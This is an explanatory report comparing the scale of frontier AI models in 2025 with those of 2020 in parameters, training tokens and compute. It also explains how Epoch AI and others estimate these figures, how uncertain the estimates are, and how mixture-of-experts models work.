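# How much larger the biggest AI models of 2025 are than those of 2020, and what the growth has bought

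## What the figures measure, and the models of 2020

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. To train a model, developers have it guess how existing text continues. An algorithm compares each guess with the real continuation and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, and the process repeats over billions of pieces of text. Three quantities measure the scale of this work: how many adjustable numbers the model has (parameters), how much text it learns from (data), and how much arithmetic the training takes (compute).

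According to a common summary, the largest AI models grew about 100-fold in parameters, 100-fold in data and 1,000-fold in compute between 2020 and 2025. These are round figures rather than measurements, and they do not quite match published trends. Epoch AI, a research organisation with a database of more than 3,700 models, defines "frontier" models as those that ranked in the top five by training compute when they came out. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute behind frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, for a total of about 10,000-fold. Five years of growth at that rate would be 3,125-fold, about three times the summary's figure. Parameter growth is lower than the summary's figure in data from Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics. Its parameter counts have doubled about once a year since 2010, which is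 32-fold over five years, but they cover AI models in general, and the largest may have grown faster.

The three factors are also inconsistent for an ordinary model, in which compute is proportional to parameters times data. A hundredfold increase in each should require a 10,000-fold increase in compute. If the 1,000-fold figure for compute is right, at least one of the other two figures is too high, or the newer models do less arithmetic per parameter.

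### The units

A parameter, also called a weight, is a number inside a model that training adjusts. An estate agent who prices flats at a set rate per square metre, plus a fixed sum for a balcony, uses a model with two parameters and adjusts both as sales come in. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

A token is the unit of text a model reads, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. As a rule of thumb, it is three quarters of an English word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI turned 16.2 billion words from web pages into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token. At that rate, a novel of 100,000 words comes to some 140,000 tokens. The ratio depends on how many different pieces the developers allow. The OpenAI team used a vocabulary of about 50,000. Adiwardana, Luong and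 colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, used only 8,000 for a Google chatbot named Meena, and 40 billion words became 61 billion tokens. Token counts from different developers are therefore not exactly comparable, but the difference is trivial beside a factor of 100.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. In this report, FLOP is a count of operations; chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. Training compute is the total FLOP used in a model's final training run. It excludes earlier experiments, which can also use a lot of compute.

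Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text by guessing the next word and checking it against the actual one. Post-training then uses practice with feedback to shape the model for particular tasks, for following instructions and for reasoning.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, did no further training after pretraining, so all of GPT-3's compute is pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently got about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use far more compute effectively in post-training. The total for a 2025 model can therefore include a large amount of post-training compute that has no counterpart in GPT-3.

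### Six operations per parameter per token

A short formula ties the three quantities together:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, the program multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which takes 2 operations. The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. It goes through the network's layers in reverse and calculates two things at each one: how the error depends on that layer's parameters, and how it depends on the numbers that came in from the layer before. The second result is needed to continue the calculation back to that earlier layer. Each of the two takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about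 4, for a total of 6. Kaplan and colleagues set out this count in January 2020, and Brown and colleagues used it for GPT-3.

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training, the formula gives

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

The published figure, 3.14 × 10²³, differs slightly because Brown and colleagues used the more exact parameter count of 174.6 billion in the same formula. If eight billion people each did one sum a second without a break, they would need about 1.2 million years to finish.

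The formula is an approximation because it ignores part of the computation in attention, the step in which the model relates the tokens of a passage to one another. Brown and colleagues say attention usually takes less than 10% of the total computation for the models they looked at. For GPT-3, with 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and passages of 2,048 tokens, the attention term that Kaplan and colleagues dropped is about 1.4% of the computation in the forward pass.

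Two counting rules have larger effects. First, tokens count each time the model processes them, so a text processed four times counts four times. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the organisation fills in its database, gives a formula with a separate factor for the number of passes through the data. Second, parameters count only if they are used to process a given token. These can be a small part of the total in a mixture of experts, a design in which each token goes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks.

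The GPT-3 data figure that belongs in the formula is 300 billion, the number of tokens the model processed in training. Those tokens came from a collection of about 500 billion, which Brown and colleagues sampled unevenly, favouring the parts they thought better. The model trained on English Wikipedia 3.4 times over and on less than half of the filtered web pages. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, gives a third figure, 570 gigabytes, as the text GPT-3 trained on, but in the GPT-3 paper that is the size of the filtered web pages alone.

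### The large models of 2020

The record for model size was already rising fast when 2020 began. Brown and colleagues list earlier language models of 100 million parameters, then 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and 17 billion. Microsoft announced the last of these, Turing-NLG, on 10 February 2020, as reported in BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020). In its announcement, *Turing-NLG*, Microsoft called the model the largest ever published. According to the same post, training ran for 300,000 steps, each on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. That makes about 157 billion tokens and, by the formula, 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. GPT-3 followed in May with ten times the parameters, twice the tokens and so about twenty times the compute.

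GPT-3 held the size record for about a month or longer, depending on what one counts. In June, *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) described a Google translation model with 600 billion parameters. It is a mixture of experts, in which every other layer contains 2,048 sub-networks and each token goes to at most two of them. The group also tried a trillion-parameter version but ran into numerical instability and left out the results.

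Training the 600-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens took surprisingly little computing time. It ran for four days on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, or 22 core-years. Lepikhin and colleagues also trained a dense model, in which every token uses all the parameters, on the same texts. That model had 2.3 billion parameters, about one 260th as many, but took 235.5 core-years. It also translated worse, averaging 36.9 against the larger model's 44.3 on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation resembles a human one.

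Meena, from January, has only 2.6 billion parameters, but Adiwardana and colleagues trained it on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, about 10 trillion tokens in all. Training took 30 days on 2,048 TPU v3 cores, or about 168 core-years, nearly eight times what the 600-billion-parameter translation model needed on the same kind of chip.

| Model | Developer, month of 2020 | Parameters | Tokens read in training | Training compute |
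|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Google, January | 2.6 billion | about 10 trillion (61 billion, 164 times) | up to 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, by the formula |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft, February | 17 billion | about 157 billion | 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, by the formula |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, May | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, published |
| GShard | Google, June | 600 billion, few active per token | 1 trillion | 22 TPU v3 core-years |

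The formula probably overstates Meena's compute, since one part of the model reads the conversation and another writes the reply, and no token goes through both. Meena still belongs near the top. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), a report for Epoch AI, counts only two models of 2020 above 10²³ FLOP, Meena and GPT-3. That count comes from the body of the report, as of April 2024; the report's summary gives 11, which is inconsistent with the body. Such counts also change as researchers find more models. As of October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) showed the number of models above that threshold growing from two in 2017 to five by 2020. By any of these counts, training at GPT-3's scale was rare.

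### What a hundredfold is a hundredfold of

Among these four models, GShard has the most parameters, Meena was trained on the most tokens, and GPT-3 used the most compute. Every growth factor from 2020 to 2025 therefore depends on which of them is treated as the largest model of 2020.

A hundredfold increase in parameters means 1.7 trillion from Turing-NLG, 17.5 trillion from GPT-3 and 60 trillion from GShard. For data, a hundredfold increase means about 16 trillion tokens from Turing-NLG and 30 trillion from GPT-3. From Meena it means a quadrillion, or only 6 trillion if each of its tokens is counted once. A thousandfold increase in compute means 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP from Turing-NLG and 3.1 × 10²⁶ from GPT-3, a twentyfold difference, though the two models came out three months apart.

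GPT-3 is the baseline here unless another model is named. OpenAI published all three of its figures, which are not all available for most later models, and it used the most compute of the four. It is also a general text model, like the 2025 systems people usually have in mind, whereas GShard only translates. GShard's 600 billion parameters also call for caution because two years later it was still unclear whether a parameter in a mixture of experts is worth as much as one in a dense model. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), from Nvidia and Microsoft, calls its 530-billion-parameter model the largest "monolithic" one to date. It sets aside the bigger sparse models because it was unclear whether they used their parameters as efficiently or generalised as well. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* makes a similar distinction, calling GPT-3 the largest known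 dense language model.

People may object to GPT-3 as a baseline because it doesn't give the growth factor they prefer. Someone who wants a larger factor can start from Turing-NLG, which still held the record for parameters in the spring of 2020, and get a result ten times higher for the same 2025 model.

### Largest, most compute, most capable

"Largest" ought to mean most parameters, but writers also use it for the model with the most training compute, and readers tend to take it to mean "best". These three don't always go together. In the translation experiment, the model with 260 times the parameters took a tenth of the chip time and translated better. Brown and colleagues report that on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 beat the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG with less than a third of the compute. The smaller model was given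 a few solved examples in its prompt, so the result reflects differences in prompting as well as in the models.

The same thing happened in 2025. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5, released that August, with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had put its effort into post-training a smaller model, and GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth took more than three times the training compute of GPT-4 but did not clearly outperform the best models from competing laboratories. GPT-4.5 may also have disappointed OpenAI. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

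## How sizes, data and compute are found or estimated

OpenAI published the size, training data and compute of GPT-3 but has published none of these for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so comparisons of 2025 with 2020 usually set an estimate against a known figure. Most of the estimates people quote come from a single database, kept by Epoch AI. Its staff add models from papers, conference proceedings, press releases and news, helped by a weekly automated search, and try to enter each major model within two weeks of its release. They flag a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, drew many citations, had over a million monthly users, was historically important or cost more than a million dollars to train.

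Each entry also records where the compute figure came from. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data, lists five possibilities: the developer reported the figure, or Epoch AI counted the operations or estimated the figure from the hardware, the cost, or test scores. These run roughly from most to least reliable.

### Reported figures and counted operations

Epoch AI uses the developer's own compute figure where there is one, but developers rarely report it for the largest models. In mid-2025, Epoch AI compiled a list of 33 models that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a threshold in the European Union's AI Act. It marked only one figure as directly reported, 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Inflection-2. The developer, Inflection, said only that the next version, Inflection-2.5, took 40% of GPT-4's compute. That would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, but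 the list gives 1.0 × 10²⁵ because Epoch AI assumed that the better model took at least as much compute as the one before it. GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, so this assumption can fail.

Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in one step. Some developers count this step as one operation, but Epoch AI counts it as two, so mixing the conventions introduces a twofold error in compute comparisons.

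If the developer gives parameters and tokens instead, compute is estimated at six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI's estimation guide also includes a layer-by-layer count for the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors. A forward pass takes about 310 million operations per token, and adding the backward pass triples that. Google trained the model for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, which brings the total to 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The six-operation rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ for the model's 213 million parameters, over a third more. Most of the excess comes from 62 million parameters in tables of word vectors, which the program looks up without multiplying anything. In GPT-3 such a table holds less than half a percent of the parameters, so the rule is much more accurate there.

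Epoch AI prefers counting operations to working from hardware because this avoids guessing how efficiently the chips ran. But the developer has to publish both inputs and, for a mixture of experts, the number of active parameters. The models with a counted figure in Epoch AI's list include Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP), Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and ByteDance's Doubao-pro. None comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

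### Chips, speed and time

When the size or the data is secret, the machinery may still be known. Then

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of a chip × utilisation × training time.

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach. They spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. OpenAI disclosed only the chip type, Nvidia's V100, and the amount of chip time, equivalent to one chip running for about 2,500 days. At 125 trillion operations a second and 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI assumed the rest, including the number format, which affects the peak speed because a chip runs faster on numbers with fewer digits.

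Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, is a harder case. The inputs come from several places:

- **Chips.** SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) reports that xAI built its Colossus supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* infers from the timing that Grok 3's pretraining ran there.
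- **Time.** R&D World, citing Wikipedia, has about 200 million chip-hours. On 100,000 chips that is 2,000 hours, or 83 days.
- **Peak speed.** An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this figure for the H800, a version for the Chinese market with the same peak.
- **Utilisation.** xAI has not published it. The middle of Epoch AI's usual range is 40%.

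The result is

200 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

or anything from 2.1 to 3.6 × 10²⁶ as utilisation goes from 30% to 50%.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, based on training time, available hardware and statements from xAI and Musk, and labels the estimate "high-precision". Reaching that total in 200 million chip-hours would take 65% utilisation, which is unusually high. The real run may have been longer, and xAI may also have used 8-bit numbers for part of the work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak 8-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second, twice its 16-bit speed, and the database counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally.

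The estimate for Grok 3 can also be checked using xAI's comparisons with earlier models. SiliconANGLE reports that xAI researchers said at the launch that Grok 3 took 10 to 15 times the compute of Grok 2. Epoch AI estimates Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put Grok 3 at 3.0 to 4.5 × 10²⁶. xAI's announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), claims ten times the compute of "previous state-of-the-art models" without naming any. If xAI meant GPT-4, Grok 3 took about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and if it meant GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10²⁶. The estimates agree within a factor of about two, but they are not independent, since nearly all of them rely on information from xAI. Grok 3 took between 670 and 1,500 times the compute of GPT-3.

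Epoch AI estimated the compute for Grok 4, from July 2025, by starting with what it knew of Grok 3's training and making assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up. This gave 246 million H100-hours. Epoch AI warns that the xAI statements it relied on are often vague. In its database summary, it puts the total at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would mean 57% utilisation at 16-bit precision.

That looks high for a run with so much reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training in which a model attempts problems and learns from the results. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. While a model is writing out its attempts, the chips run much less efficiently than in pretraining. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining on H800s, but for reinforcement learning they give 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the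 appendix. Whichever range is right, the chips probably do considerably less arithmetic in an hour of reinforcement learning than in an hour of pretraining.

Musk said at the Grok 4 launch that the model had "100 times more training than Grok 2", according to R&D World. That would be 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times Epoch AI's figure. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports a narrower claim from xAI, that Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3 did. This claim fits the chip-hours better than Musk's. If reinforcement learning was a small part of Grok 3's training, increasing it tenfold would raise the total far less than tenfold.

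A model's compute figure also depends on whether it includes training done after pretraining. Epoch AI's guide includes pretraining in the figure and puts fine-tuning in a separate column, while Our World in Data describes the same figure as pretraining plus fine-tuning. Including later training makes no difference to the figure for GPT-3 but could make a large difference for Grok 4.

For other models, the hardware inputs come from leaks and remarks. Transformer cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that suggest OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Josh You says there that an H100 is about three times as good as an A100. On that basis, Epoch AI's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 implies 31% utilisation, which is plausible. Remarks can also be ambiguous. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, the head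 of Nvidia said OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, on more than 100,000 "Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72", the name of a 72-chip rack. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of more than 100,000 chips. Taking Huang's remark to mean racks would give a figure 72 times too high.

### From dollars to operations

Dividing a training budget by the hourly rental price of a chip gives an estimate of the chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts into FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $10 million buys 5 million hours and about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, using the known training cost and the prices of the cloud provider Scaleway.

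Estimating compute from cost adds uncertainty about the price to uncertainty about utilisation. Denain and Wu allow for prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and utilisation of 15–35%. A dollar buys 4.7 times as much compute at $1.50 and 35% as it does at $3.00 and 15%. The total cost is often known only roughly too. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which Epoch AI converts to between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The list gives 3.4 × 10²⁵, close to the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

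Many published training costs are calculated from compute estimates, so they are not independent evidence of how much compute was used. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, using two methods, one based on rental prices and the other on the purchase price of the chips plus electricity. The methods agree on the price per chip-hour, but both assume 246 million chip-hours, so if that number is wrong, both costs are wrong by the same factor.

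### From test scores to compute

When there is no usable information about a model's training, Epoch AI can still look at how well the model performs. Models with more training compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Epoch AI turns this around to estimate compute from scores:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks, for models with known compute and for those in question.
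2. For each benchmark, fit a curve of score against compute through the known models. The curve is S-shaped: scores start near the bottom, climb, and level off near the top. Leave out known models that got less from their compute than Meta's Llama 3 family, because newer methods get a higher score from the same compute.
3. Find the point on each curve where it reaches the unknown model's score, and read off the compute.
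4. Take the median of these readings over all the benchmarks.

To test the method, Epoch AI removed seven models of known compute, refitted the curves without them and estimated their compute from their scores. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0, and five of the seven were too high. The closest was 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Qwen-2, which actually used 3.0 × 10²⁴, and the furthest off was 4.6 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0 × 10²⁴. The sample is small, and its largest model, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, used much less compute than the largest of 2025.

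The method assumes that a newer model gets as much from its compute as the known models did. If it gets more, the estimate comes out too high. Epoch AI therefore did not apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models Epoch had estimated this way.

Scores are not a reliable guide to the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and this extra computing at the time of the question raises their scores. A curve fitted to models that answer straight away would attribute the whole gain to training compute. Epoch AI therefore gives no number for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and judges only that they exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, based on their probable base models and their developers' resources. In all, eight of the 33 models on the list have no number. By late 2025 most of the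 leading models were reasoning models, so estimating from scores, the method of last resort, is least useful for the models people most want to know about.

Epoch AI also warns against using these estimates to study how performance depends on compute. The estimates are based on an assumed relation between the two, so plotting them would only reproduce that assumption.

### Two estimates for GPT-4.5

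Different methods give very different estimates for GPT-4.5, from February 2025. Epoch AI's list gives a figure inferred from benchmarks of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 200 times GPT-3. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, that much compute would cost $90 million. But in its September 2025 newsletter, Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5's training to have cost only slightly less than Grok 4's, which it puts at around $500 million. At the same rate and utilisation, $500 million would buy about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than five times the figure in the list. The newsletter's own figures are also inconsistent. Its main text uses about $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining, while the comparison with Grok 4 is in a note to the same sentence.

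In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI works from the hardware because it has better evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and training time than about its FLOP. It estimates, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that the model was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the benchmark figure, and the high ends give 5.6 × 10²⁶. Brockman called GPT-6 Astra OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 chips, which supports the upper limit on the size of GPT-4.5's cluster.

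The hardware estimate is more credible because GPT-4.5 is larger than any model in the benchmark test. A hardware figure in the middle of the range, about 2.6 × 10²⁶, is four times the benchmark figure, which is within the benchmark method's known error. The benchmark figure may also be low because test scores indicate how much compute a typical model would need to perform as well, and GPT-4.5 may have got less out of its training than OpenAI had hoped. The hardware inputs imply that GPT-4.5 used between 390 and 1,800 times as much compute as GPT-3, compared with 200 times for the benchmark estimate.

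### How wide the bounds are

Epoch AI gives each record one of three labels. "Confident" means there is a 90% probability that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate. For "likely" the factor is 10, and for "speculative" it is 31. The label describes the least certain of size, data and compute, so a model with a published parameter count can still be "speculative" because of its compute. A record can still be "confident" if the utilisation had to be guessed, because the usual range is narrow. Epoch AI's guide gives a medical model called MedBERT as an example of "likely", because its developers reported training for one week on one V100 but not the number format, which could change the compute fourfold. The guide's example of "speculative" is GPT-4.

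Nearly all the uncertainty in any ratio with GPT-3 comes from the figure for the newer model. Grok 4's central estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, is about 1,600 times GPT-3's training compute.

| Label | 90% bounds on the estimate | Resulting multiple of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3-fold either way | 530 to 4,800 |
| Likely | 10-fold either way | 160 to 16,000 |
| Speculative | 31-fold either way | 51 to 49,000 |

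Even at the "confident" level, the 2025 estimate has threefold bounds, so it is too imprecise to distinguish a 1,000-fold increase from a 3,000-fold one. If the 2020 figure were also an estimate with threefold bounds, and the two errors were independent, the ratio would be uncertain by a factor of about five.

For the largest models, these general-purpose upper bounds are too high, because the number of available chips limits how much compute a developer can use. If Grok 4 had used 31 times the estimated compute, xAI's 200,000 chips would have had to run at peak speed for two and a half years, assuming they were all H100s, but xAI released Grok 4 only five months after Grok 3. No similar physical limit applies to the lower bounds, though the reported cluster size and the length of the run make a figure far below 10²⁶ unlikely.

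### Sizes and token counts of closed models

A model's price and speed offer clues to its parameter count, which chip counts and budgets do not reveal. Generating each token requires reading the model's active parameters from memory, so larger models tend to be slower and more expensive to run. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* says that Epoch AI approximates a model's size from its price and its speed in tokens per second. However, the price includes an unknown profit margin, and both clues relate to the active parameters, not the total.

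Thompson (2026), a consultant who keeps a table of more than 800 models, estimates model sizes from prices, benchmark scores, chip supply, comparisons with open models and private information from laboratories. Thompson says that an estimate of 2 trillion parameters means 1 to 3 trillion, or up to 4. In July 2025 the table listed both Grok 3 and Grok 4 at about 3 trillion, and that November Musk said that both are based on a 3-trillion-parameter model. The estimates matched Musk's figure, but Thompson chose the example, and outsiders cannot check the private information.

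A more systematic method estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. A model can work out a sum it has never seen, but it must have stored the year in which a little-known organisation was founded, and more parameters leave room for more such facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), by Bojie Li of the company Pine AI, estimates that a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits to store. Li compiled 1,400 questions whose answers are hard to guess from context, leaving out machine-learning researchers, for example, because the conferences where they publish reveal their field. As Thompson recounts, Li then related the scores of 89 models of known size to their parameter counts and used the relation to estimate the sizes of closed models.

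The method gives 3.2 trillion parameters for Grok 4, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 9.4 trillion, and 2.1 trillion for Grok 3, with an interval of 0.7 to 6.3 trillion. Musk's figure of 3 trillion is inside both intervals. But if the two models share a base, their estimates should have been the same, so later training must affect how many facts a model gets right. For GPT-5 the interval is 1.4 to 12.1 trillion, too wide to establish much more than that it is bigger than GPT-3.

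There is even less evidence for token counts. Thompson multiplies the estimated number of parameters by a typical number of tokens per parameter, then adjusts the result to fit what the laboratory has said about its compute and data. An error in the parameter count therefore carries over to the token count, and multiplying the two to estimate compute would square it. If the parameter count were too high by a factor of two, the compute estimate would be too high by a factor of four.

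### Missing figures

Developers disclosed more about their models in 2020 than they do now. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their most resource-intensive models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, which probably understates the real growth, according to the report. Developers also release less training code. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had no released code. In 2025, developers released no training code for 80 of 95 notable models and open-source code for only 4.

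Compute figures are also missing for many models, even though outsiders can estimate them. In December 2026 Our World in Data counted 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database. About half had no compute figure, and many of those were the newest leading models.

The AI Index and Our World in Data both use Epoch AI's database, the first a copy from 12 February 2026 and the second a copy from 26 November. If all three show the same compute for a model, that is one estimate. Our World in Data also gives less detail on methods. Its chart colours show only whether the developer reported the compute or Epoch AI estimated it, so a careful count of operations looks the same as a guess from test scores. Numbers derived from the shared data can still differ. Stanford HAI puts the emissions from training Grok 4 at 72,816 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, less than half of the 154,000 that Epoch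 AI calculates.

On balance, missing data makes growth since 2020 look smaller than it was. Data is missing only for 2025, and a larger model that nobody has described could only raise that year's maximum. The effect is strongest for parameters, because some of the companies that train the largest models have stopped reporting parameter counts. It is weaker for compute, because a cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to hide and the biggest runs attract the most attention. Some errors make growth look larger. Estimates inferred from benchmarks tend to be too high for efficient new models, and a company that has just finished a very large training run has a reason to boast about it. The highest compute estimates for 2025 are for xAI's models, and they depend heavily on what xAI and Musk chose to say.

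## How much larger the models are in parameters

The largest parameter count disclosed for a 2025 model is 3 trillion, for xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. That is 17 times GPT-3's 175 billion, but the ratio may overstate the growth in parameters used per token. GPT-3 uses all its parameters on every token, while most of the large models with published designs are now mixtures of experts, which use only a small share of theirs.

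### How a mixture of experts works

Each of GPT-3's layers has an attention step and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. These networks hold most of the parameters. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router that chooses among them.

Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, makes a good example because its dimensions are public. According to the model card from Kimi, it has 93 layers, all but one of them with 896 experts. In each of those 92 layers, a token goes through these steps:

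1. The token arrives as a list of 7,168 numbers. The router, a small network that learns along with the rest of the model, turns the list into 896 scores, one for each expert.
2. The program picks 16 experts on the basis of the scores. The other 880 do nothing for this token.
3. The 16 experts process the token, and so do two shared experts that handle every token.
4. The program combines the results, with more weight for experts that scored higher, and passes them to the next layer, which has a router and 896 experts of its own.

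The division of labour among experts emerges in training, without anyone assigning them subjects. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle, so developers steer the router towards an even spread. In its announcement of K3, Kimi (2026) describes balancing the load directly from the distribution of the router's scores, which removes a setting that developers otherwise have to tune carefully.

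The dimensions on the card show that most of the model's parameters are in its experts. Each expert consists of three tables of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or 33 million parameters. With 896 of these experts in each of 92 layers, they hold 2.7 trillion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters. Each token uses one in 56 of the experts' parameters, or about 49 billion. Attention, the shared experts and the other parts that every token passes through bring the active total to 104 billion.

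Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs. The model may use any of its experts for the next token, so all of them have to be in memory. Kimi K3 stores its parameters as 4-bit numbers, two to a byte, so its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes. That would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100s, with no room left for users' conversations. Kimi recommends running the model on 64 or more chips.

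The number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic a model does per token. At two operations per active parameter, Kimi K3 needs about 208 billion operations to process a token and GPT-3 needs 350 billion, not counting the attention calculations that depend on the length of the text. Kimi K3 therefore does 40% less arithmetic per token, although it has 16 times as many parameters.

*10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, compares a sparse model to a big company that puts only a few employees on each job, so that the cost of a job depends on those few and not on the total headcount. It also gives an example of how little compute it can take to train a model with a very large parameter count. Alibaba's M6 reached 10 trillion parameters in November 2021, within eighteen months of GPT-3. That was 57 times as many as GPT-3 and more than three times as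 many as Grok 4, but training took only ten days on 512 chips and 1% of the energy that GPT-3 had needed. M6 was extremely sparse, and the article rates it below today's small open models.

### The disclosed sizes of 2025

| Model | Developer and date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total, relative to GPT-3 | Active, relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, May 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 1 | 1 |
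| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 3.8 | 0.21 |
| Grok 3 | xAI, February 2025 | 3 trillion | not disclosed | 17 | unknown |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta, April 2025 (preview) | about 2 trillion | 288 billion | 11 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI, July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 5.7 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | 3 trillion | not disclosed | 17 | unknown |
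| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba, September 2025 | more than 1 trillion | not disclosed | at least 5.7 | unknown |

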